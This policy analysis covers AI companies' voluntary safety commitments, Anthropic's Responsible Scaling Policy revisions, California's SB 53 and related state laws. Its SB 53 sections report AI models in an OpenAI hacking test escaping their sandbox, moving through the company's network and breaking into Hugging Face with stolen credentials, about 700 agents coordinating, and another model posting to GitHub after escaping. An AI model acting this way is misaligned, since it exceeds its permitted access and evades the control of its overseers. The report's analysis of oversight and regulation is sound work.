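Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The time between the two dates is too short to explain this difference, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. These findings are consistent with the commitments having changed nothing, but also with their having changed a great deal at large companies and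 little at small ones.

### Specific promises did not score better

If precise wording made companies keep their promises, the fourth commitment should have scored higher than the seventh, but the two score about the same when the fourth is scored as written. Wang and colleagues gave the seventh 55% and the fourth only 34%, which is misleadingly low. The fourth commitment lets a company either create a bounty programme for AI or add AI to an existing one. Wang and colleagues treated these as two separate indicators, so a company that did exactly what it had promised could get only half marks. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one of the two, which would give the fourth commitment 50%.

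The top score, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images and received points by default. Anthropic got all four of its points this way. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight helped to run an industry group that sets standards for labelling, which gave them a reason to adopt labels apart from their White House commitment.

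Commercial interest seems to explain the results better than the precision of the commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. None met the researchers' standard for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, under formal agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models. The study covered just eight commitments, and its rubric made the vague ones precise before scoring them, so it can't rule out that wording has some effect. But the results are evidence against the idea that a clearer promise is enough to make companies act.

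### Thresholds for "intolerable" risk

The Seoul signatories also promised to develop and deploy frontier AI "responsibly", but this time the text partly specified what that meant. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, records their promise to do so "in accordance with" eight numbered commitments. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that couldn't stay below them would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

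The signatories even asked for something like a decidable criterion, writing that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". Suppose Larch decides that its risk is intolerable if a model succeeds in more than 45 of 50 simulated break-ins, while a rival sets the limit at five. If each then builds a model that succeeds in 20, the rival must withhold its model, but Larch can release its own without breaking the commitment.

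A company could also change its approach later, as long as it explained the change publicly. This was sensible given how quickly AI was developing, but it meant the firmest promise in the document, not to build a model too dangerous to control, depended on a threshold the company could change.

### Who met the Paris deadline

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, checked the 16 original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It considered every company's thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

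The promise to publish a framework required little of the companies that did best, because they already had one. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the Paris summit, it pointed to the Preparedness Framework it had published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and Google DeepMind's also came out before Seoul. By December 2025, 12 companies had frameworks, up from these three. The Seoul deadline probably prompted some of the newcomers, but by then the EU's code of practice had given companies another reason to write one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organisations that eventually signed the Seoul commitments.

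*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, is the fullest comparison of the frameworks. They work or worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

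It may be unfair to expect a young industry to match nuclear power, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found across all the frameworks. That score was 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more by copying practices already in other companies' frameworks.

The frameworks were weak even on thresholds, where the Seoul text had asked for clarity. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had kept such commitments. They assessed only what the companies had written, so a low score doesn't prove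 a company was careless in practice.

### An exception for competitors

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies that had led the way on frameworks gave themselves more room to respond to less careful rivals. Anthropic's original policy had allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless company was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the second version of the policy, in October 2024, broadened this exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

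Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. OpenAI's original framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. The April 2025 revision said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

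One decent argument for such exceptions is that if Larch stops work and a reckless rival carries on, the world still gets the dangerous model and Larch loses its influence. But if several companies may each relax when a rival does, a single lapse can release them all. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively. It also makes a promise harder to check, because an outsider has to know how well the competitor's safeguards work too.

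### Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2026

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was built on conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, it would require a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic would have to wait until those safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

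Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months. In the first revision, in October 2024, it admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, which it said it had no reliable way to calculate. Anthropic disclosed these breaches itself and faced no consequences. The three-day delay counted as a breach because Anthropic had specified an interval, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done.

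Anthropic made a much larger revision in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares this version with the earlier promises, mostly as Williams and Freund describe them.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "A public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | A commitment to delay highly capable models in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
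| Preventing governments from stealing model weights | A safeguard Anthropic would need at a higher level of capability | One of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" on its own |
| AI that does AI research | Extra duties once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | One higher threshold: a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
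| Future plans | Required safeguards for the next two levels | A published list of goals that "are not hard commitments" |

The two situations in the first row leave out a third that may well be more likely than either. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay until its own protections are as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. If Anthropic is level with two competitors, one careful and one careless, neither commitment applies, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe.

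The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. Outsiders must review the report if it concerns a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant material from the public version. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

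### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

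The threshold for AI research had the same problem, although "an entry-level researcher" sounds concrete. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic said that ruling out this threshold was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It was therefore possible to tell whether Anthropic was keeping the old promise only while models were obviously far below the threshold, but outsiders most needed to know as models approached it.

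Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave a company a motive to find that its model fell just short of a threshold, because declaring the threshold crossed would require it to adopt costly safeguards or stop work.

Anthropic's second reason was political. It had hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic says its uncertainty about the thresholds made for "a weak external case" for wider action. If that is right, vague thresholds can hold back regulation in a way that critics of ethics washing rarely discuss. Anthropic wanted to use its promise to argue for a law, but it couldn't show that any model had crossed a threshold.

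The third reason was the difficulty of meeting the higher levels' requirements. These would probably have included protection against the most capable state-backed hackers, and Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the highest standard of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by making the higher levels easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

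Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says he had been pushing for the change for about a year and that a recent loss of hope in regulation did not prompt it. He thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years. He thought such a pause would be a mistake unless other developers also stopped. He has also come to believe that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that policies that look "frustratingly vague" can have a huge impact.

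Karnofsky has a stake in defending a policy he wrote, but he also provides some of the best evidence that the earlier, more specific promise changed what the company did. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain kinds of misuse without something like the old policy. Researchers developed the filters largely because of pressure from the policy, and many departments with other priorities had to help get them working. This is one insider's judgment, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Still, it is evidence of what the promise changed, which Wang and colleagues' scores can't measure.

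### How outsiders took the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments by AI companies are worthless. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the old text contained an exception for cases where competitors were careless. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

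Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also point out that if the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

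Whether the new policy is consistent with the Seoul commitments is debatable. Anthropic explained its changes publicly, as the Seoul text requires. But signatories also committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, and version 3.0 allows Anthropic to go ahead partly because competitors' models are already dangerous. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies consider "other relevant risk factors" when defining a threshold, and that competitors are one such factor. Since each signatory defines "intolerable" for itself, nobody else has the authority to reject that answer.

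Later versions partly restored the idea of pausing, in softer language. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover, a promise it could keep without pausing.

### Whether companies withdraw precise promises more often

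At first sight, the record suggests that vague commitments last longer than precise ones. Anthropic dropped its three-month interval, its sixfold safety margin and its implied promise to pause. By contrast, no signatory appears to have withdrawn its promise to the White House to "advance privacy". Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments even after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

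But how precise a promise was doesn't neatly predict whether Anthropic kept it. The ASL-3 protections, among the most detailed parts of the old policy, survived. The next level, ASL-4, disappeared although Anthropic had never clearly defined it. The burden of compliance explains this better, since Anthropic had already put the ASL-3 protections in place, while ASL-4 might have forced it to stop work. The promise to pause was quite clear about what Anthropic would do but much less clear about when.

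Vague promises are also easier to abandon unnoticed. If Larch has promised to test every model with 50 simulated break-ins and wants to stop, it must either change the published policy or break it in a way outsiders can detect. If it has promised only to test "responsibly", it can cut the number from 50 to five without changing the policy. A count of withdrawn promises would include the first case and miss the second, so precise promises would look less durable even if companies abandoned both kinds equally often.

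However, companies may be more likely to withdraw a precise commitment if the number or method they fixed in advance turns out to be a poor choice, as Anthropic says happened with its testing interval. California's SB 53 gives companies another reason to remove promises they might not keep, because they can be fined for breaking a published one. The law has since led to a dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework.

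A fairer comparison would take every clause in the first version of each framework, rate how precise and how burdensome it was, and record which clauses survived. Anthropic's policy would be fairly easy to include because the company publishes old versions and a log of changes, but other companies' frameworks would be harder. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without such logs outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

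## California's SB 53, which makes companies follow safety rules they wrote themselves

Until 2026, an American AI company that broke its own safety framework usually risked little more than bad publicity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

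### What changed between the two bills

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | None |
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm | Describe how the company assesses its models, and publish a summary of the results |
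| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, mainly if it caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone was harmed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |

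SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53, would have required AI developers to take "reasonable care." The phrase is vague, but a court would have interpreted it. SB 53 dropped it, and no outsider now decides whether a company was careful enough. SB 1047 would therefore have demanded more of companies than SB 53 does, despite its vaguer language.

The maximum fines also fell. If a model that took $500 million of computing to train caused harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

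### Which requests the companies got

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, has compiled the companies' positions on SB 1047. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic objected to the original text, won changes that softened it, and then told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

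| Request | Who made it | Outcome in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No compulsory risk assessments before release | Google DeepMind and Meta, 2024 | Mostly met, since companies design their own assessments |
| No compulsory third-party evaluations | OpenAI, 2024 | Met |
| No compulsory incident reports | OpenAI, 2024 | Refused, but few incidents qualify |
| Leave the subject to the federal government | Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | Refused, though the state can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports |
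| Spare smaller companies the full burden | OpenAI, 2025 | Met, through a revenue threshold |

In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI also asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both are voluntary, so OpenAI was proposing that voluntary commitments replace state duties. The proposal mostly failed. According to the Counsel Stack copy of the law, federal rules can substitute for California's only on incident reporting, and only if they are at least roughly as strict.

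Both lobbying and expert advice influenced SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom consulted a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 adopted key elements of that report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The experts' advice helps explain why the bill focused on disclosure, but not why the final version dropped outside audits. In July 2025, the bill still required yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described this requirement as a way to carry out the experts' recommendation on third-party assessment.

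*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. That is a plausible explanation for removing the audits, since the experts had favored them. But the immediate loss was small, because the audits would not have started until 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop.

Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't easily explain why he signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give people a false sense of security, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 also covers only very large models, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". The veto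 of his previous bill gave Wiener a strong reason to compromise, whether or not companies lobbied him.

### How SB 53 works, step by step

1. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties below apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.
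2. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from a model that helps create certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds, tests models, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages models it uses only internally.
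3. The company must follow its framework. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.
4. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework, with their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statutory text on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page sets an interval of three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses.
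5. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert the authorities.
6. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties against large developers. A court can impose up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. Violations include breaking the framework and making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with it.

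Suppose Larch is large enough for SB 53 to cover it, and its framework forbids releasing a model that succeeds in more than 45 of 50 simulated break-ins. The attorney general can sue if Larch releases a model that succeeds in 46, but releasing one that succeeds in 44 follows the framework, even though that model could break into nearly any hospital. Larch could also raise the limit to 48 before releasing the model that succeeds in 46. The law appears to let Larch publish the new limit and its reasons up to 30 days after the change, when the model may already be out.

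SB 53 turned a voluntary commitment into a legal requirement. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen months later, California made publication compulsory and gave the attorney general power to penalise breaches. Cal OES explains that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

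SB 53 also clearly leaves definitions to the companies it regulates. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in a later analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Unlike the European Commission's AI Office, no California agency has a specific power to reject a framework as too weak. California therefore made enforceable the same kind of documents that Stelling and colleagues had scored at a median of 18%. The documents' vague wording didn't prevent this, because an enforcer, rather than the legislature, would have to decide what each framework meant.

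### An ambiguous clause about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a framework's meaning came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so because it couldn't rule out that the coding model might automate serious attacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at this level. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

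The dispute turned on a few phrases in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Where the wording appears | What it provides | Whose reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Column of required safeguards for "High" cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition | The Midas Project's |
| Column describing the risk, in the same row | A model might bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
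| Separate table, in the row on long-range autonomy | A misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Either |

OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and would clarify what it meant.

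Critics thought this was too convenient. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so Calvin had an interest in seeing it enforced. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model.

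At least one reader was unsure what the clause meant before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, listed safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, but added "probably". That is some evidence that the clause was genuinely ambiguous, though the post leaned towards the reading that OpenAI later rejected.

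OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its internal monitoring wouldn't be adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI therefore probably broke its framework, unless its internal use of the model was not "large-scale".

Even under OpenAI's reading, somebody still has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and relied on substitute tests, on which it said the model did not perform at a worrying level. According to the system card, a US government institute also saw the model find new results in cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. Outsiders might therefore doubt OpenAI's conclusion, although working for a long time on an assigned task isn't the same as conducting an attack without direction. OpenAI had assumed the worst about cybersecurity because it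 lacked proof either way, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

A court could choose between the readings. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against its drafter, which would favour the Midas Project, but they also tend to interpret penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action under SB 53 by early December 2026.

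### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53. It describes "risk tiers" from one to three. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by not publishing tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) confirms that the models' system cards don't mention the tiers.

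OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had published assessments of the models under the older framework, including a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability.

Some of the missing information is therefore easy to reconstruct.

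| Risk category | Tiers in the new framework | Can outsiders work out the tier from a Preparedness Framework rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Yes, because "Critical" has almost the same definition as Tier 3 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Three, as part of a category that includes nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes, because "High" has the same definition as Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | There is no tier to work out |
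| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls mostly "exploratory" | No, because the older framework has no equivalent rating |

The serious gap is loss of control, which had recently happened at OpenAI. Whether the gap is illegal depends on how one reads the new framework. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and doesn't promise to publish each model's tier. But OpenAI does say that it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model, and SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of the results. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, that tier would seem to count as a result. If it never assigned one, it would have to argue that doing so wasn't appropriate or practicable.

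The three alleged violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million if a court counted one violation per release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, stresses how little the law requires, since companies choose their own rules and then only have to follow them.

OpenAI's SB 53 framework is in some ways weaker than its voluntary one. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. The SB 53 framework doesn't require such a halt at Tier 3. It promises "appropriate" mitigations and says OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk OpenAI considers unacceptable. It also describes the Preparedness Framework as sometimes going beyond what the law requires. If a court agrees that only the newer document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, OpenAI could break some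 of its firmest promises without violating the law's duty to follow that framework, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

This could be evidence that letting companies define a rule's terms weakens the rule, since OpenAI wrote more cautiously once its words could lead to fines. But the newer document also covers loss of control and manipulation, which aren't separate tracked categories in the older one. OpenAI wrote the newer document partly for the EU's code of practice, so the difference isn't purely a response to California's law.

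### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to OpenAI's account, which KQED summarises, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

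The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part after finding a shared message board. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

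| Reportable incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No, since nobody was reported hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, since the damage was far below the law's threshold |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but again nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

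The last kind doesn't require an injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED treats OpenAI's test as excluded. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, though, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. The state has a better argument that the incident wasn't "deceptive", because exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously a deception. Either way, the clauses about death and injury were easy to apply, and they excluded an event that nearly everybody involved considered alarming.

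SB 1047 would probably have come closer to covering the OpenAI incident. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it couldn't have argued that the law didn't apply because nobody was injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill, although Wiener also told KQED that SB 53 is still a strong law.

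The incident revived the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex. Some experts in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards against misalignment. It is unclear whether a sandbox test counts as "large-scale internal deployment", or whether those safeguards would have stopped the attack.

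Other officials cited older laws. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes, which apply whether or not a company has written a framework. They also asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the intrusion.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

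This definition is fairly precise and would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover a model that escapes its sandbox without attacking anyone else. Another unreleased OpenAI model did roughly that when it got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this a day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's request for better internal security might help prevent such escapes, but the incident definition would leave many of them out.

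Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors by raising their costs, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had written in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". This concern is limited as long as most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if legislators lowered the threshold.

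OpenAI went further in September. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that the company backed four bills then awaiting Newsom's decision, including one on independent risk assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. In 2024 it had opposed SB 1047, partly over third-party evaluations. OpenAI's general support for safety was much the same in both years, so it was a poor guide to which laws the company would accept. The break-in is a likelier reason for the change, but OpenAI had also begun in June to promote a federal framework based on state laws, and backing the bills may have served that plan.

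### How much detail to require, and who should check it

SB 53 leaves open how much a framework should commit a company to. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies the level of detail as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report treats the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and the government checks their claims. Since writing the report, one contributor has joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, both of which the law directly affects.

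More detail would make a framework easier to check. If OpenAI had written that every model with High cybersecurity capability needs misalignment safeguards "whether or not it has long-range autonomy", the February dispute would have been much shorter. But companies have a reason to avoid precise promises, because breaking them could lead to fines. The state could counter this by setting a minimum level of detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to use numerical thresholds tied to risk, and a regulator could in principle require every large developer to do so. However, as Anthropic found with its own policy, it is hard to choose numbers that still make sense a year later.

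Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case shows why, since the public learned about the attack from the two companies involved. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, and none of these incidents triggered SB 53. Nobody outside the other developers knows how many more escapes there have been.

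New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill. Its June 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Like SB 1047's "reasonable care", this was a standard for courts to interpret. Industry groups with ties to Google and Meta urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. As in California, companies will write their own frameworks, but they will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The main duties take effect in 2027.

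Illinois, like California, lets companies write their own safety frameworks, but it also requires a third party to audit their safety practices. Its legislature passed the law, SB 315, in 2026, and Faegre Drinker (2026) describes it as the first in America to require such audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it, and by November Singer, Ziosi and colleagues counted Illinois among the states with a framework like California's. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have asked in private whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the disputed safeguards and seen whether the company had assigned a loss-of-control tier to GPT-6 Astra. But the auditor checks only whether a company keeps its own commitments, however lax they are.

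## The 2026 White House agreement and the contest over federal AI law

While California, New York and Illinois were passing laws on frontier AI, the federal government had no comparable law. Instead, six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. About 18 months earlier, the industry had told the federal government what it wanted, so we can compare its requests with the agreement.

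### What companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025, the White House invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan, and that April it published 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of them closely and had a Google language model label all of them. The model gave each response two of six labels. The six included "accelerationist", for people who stress speed and deregulation, and "responsible AI advocate", for people who stress fairness and accountability.

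The technology industry mostly wanted light regulation and federal preemption of state laws, and appealed to American leadership, national security and innovation. Established suppliers of business technology often presented themselves as responsible AI advocates, while frontier developers and internet platforms tended to be accelerationists. Anthropic was one of very few companies that argued for safety. Civil society groups emphasized trust, accountability and preventing harm more than the industry did.

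The companies with the most at stake in frontier rules therefore seem to have relied less on the language of responsibility than older firms did. This fits the news coverage that Birhane and colleagues studied, where warnings about lost innovation were more common than promises of self-regulation. If ethics language does weaken federal rules, it probably isn't the industry's main way of doing so.

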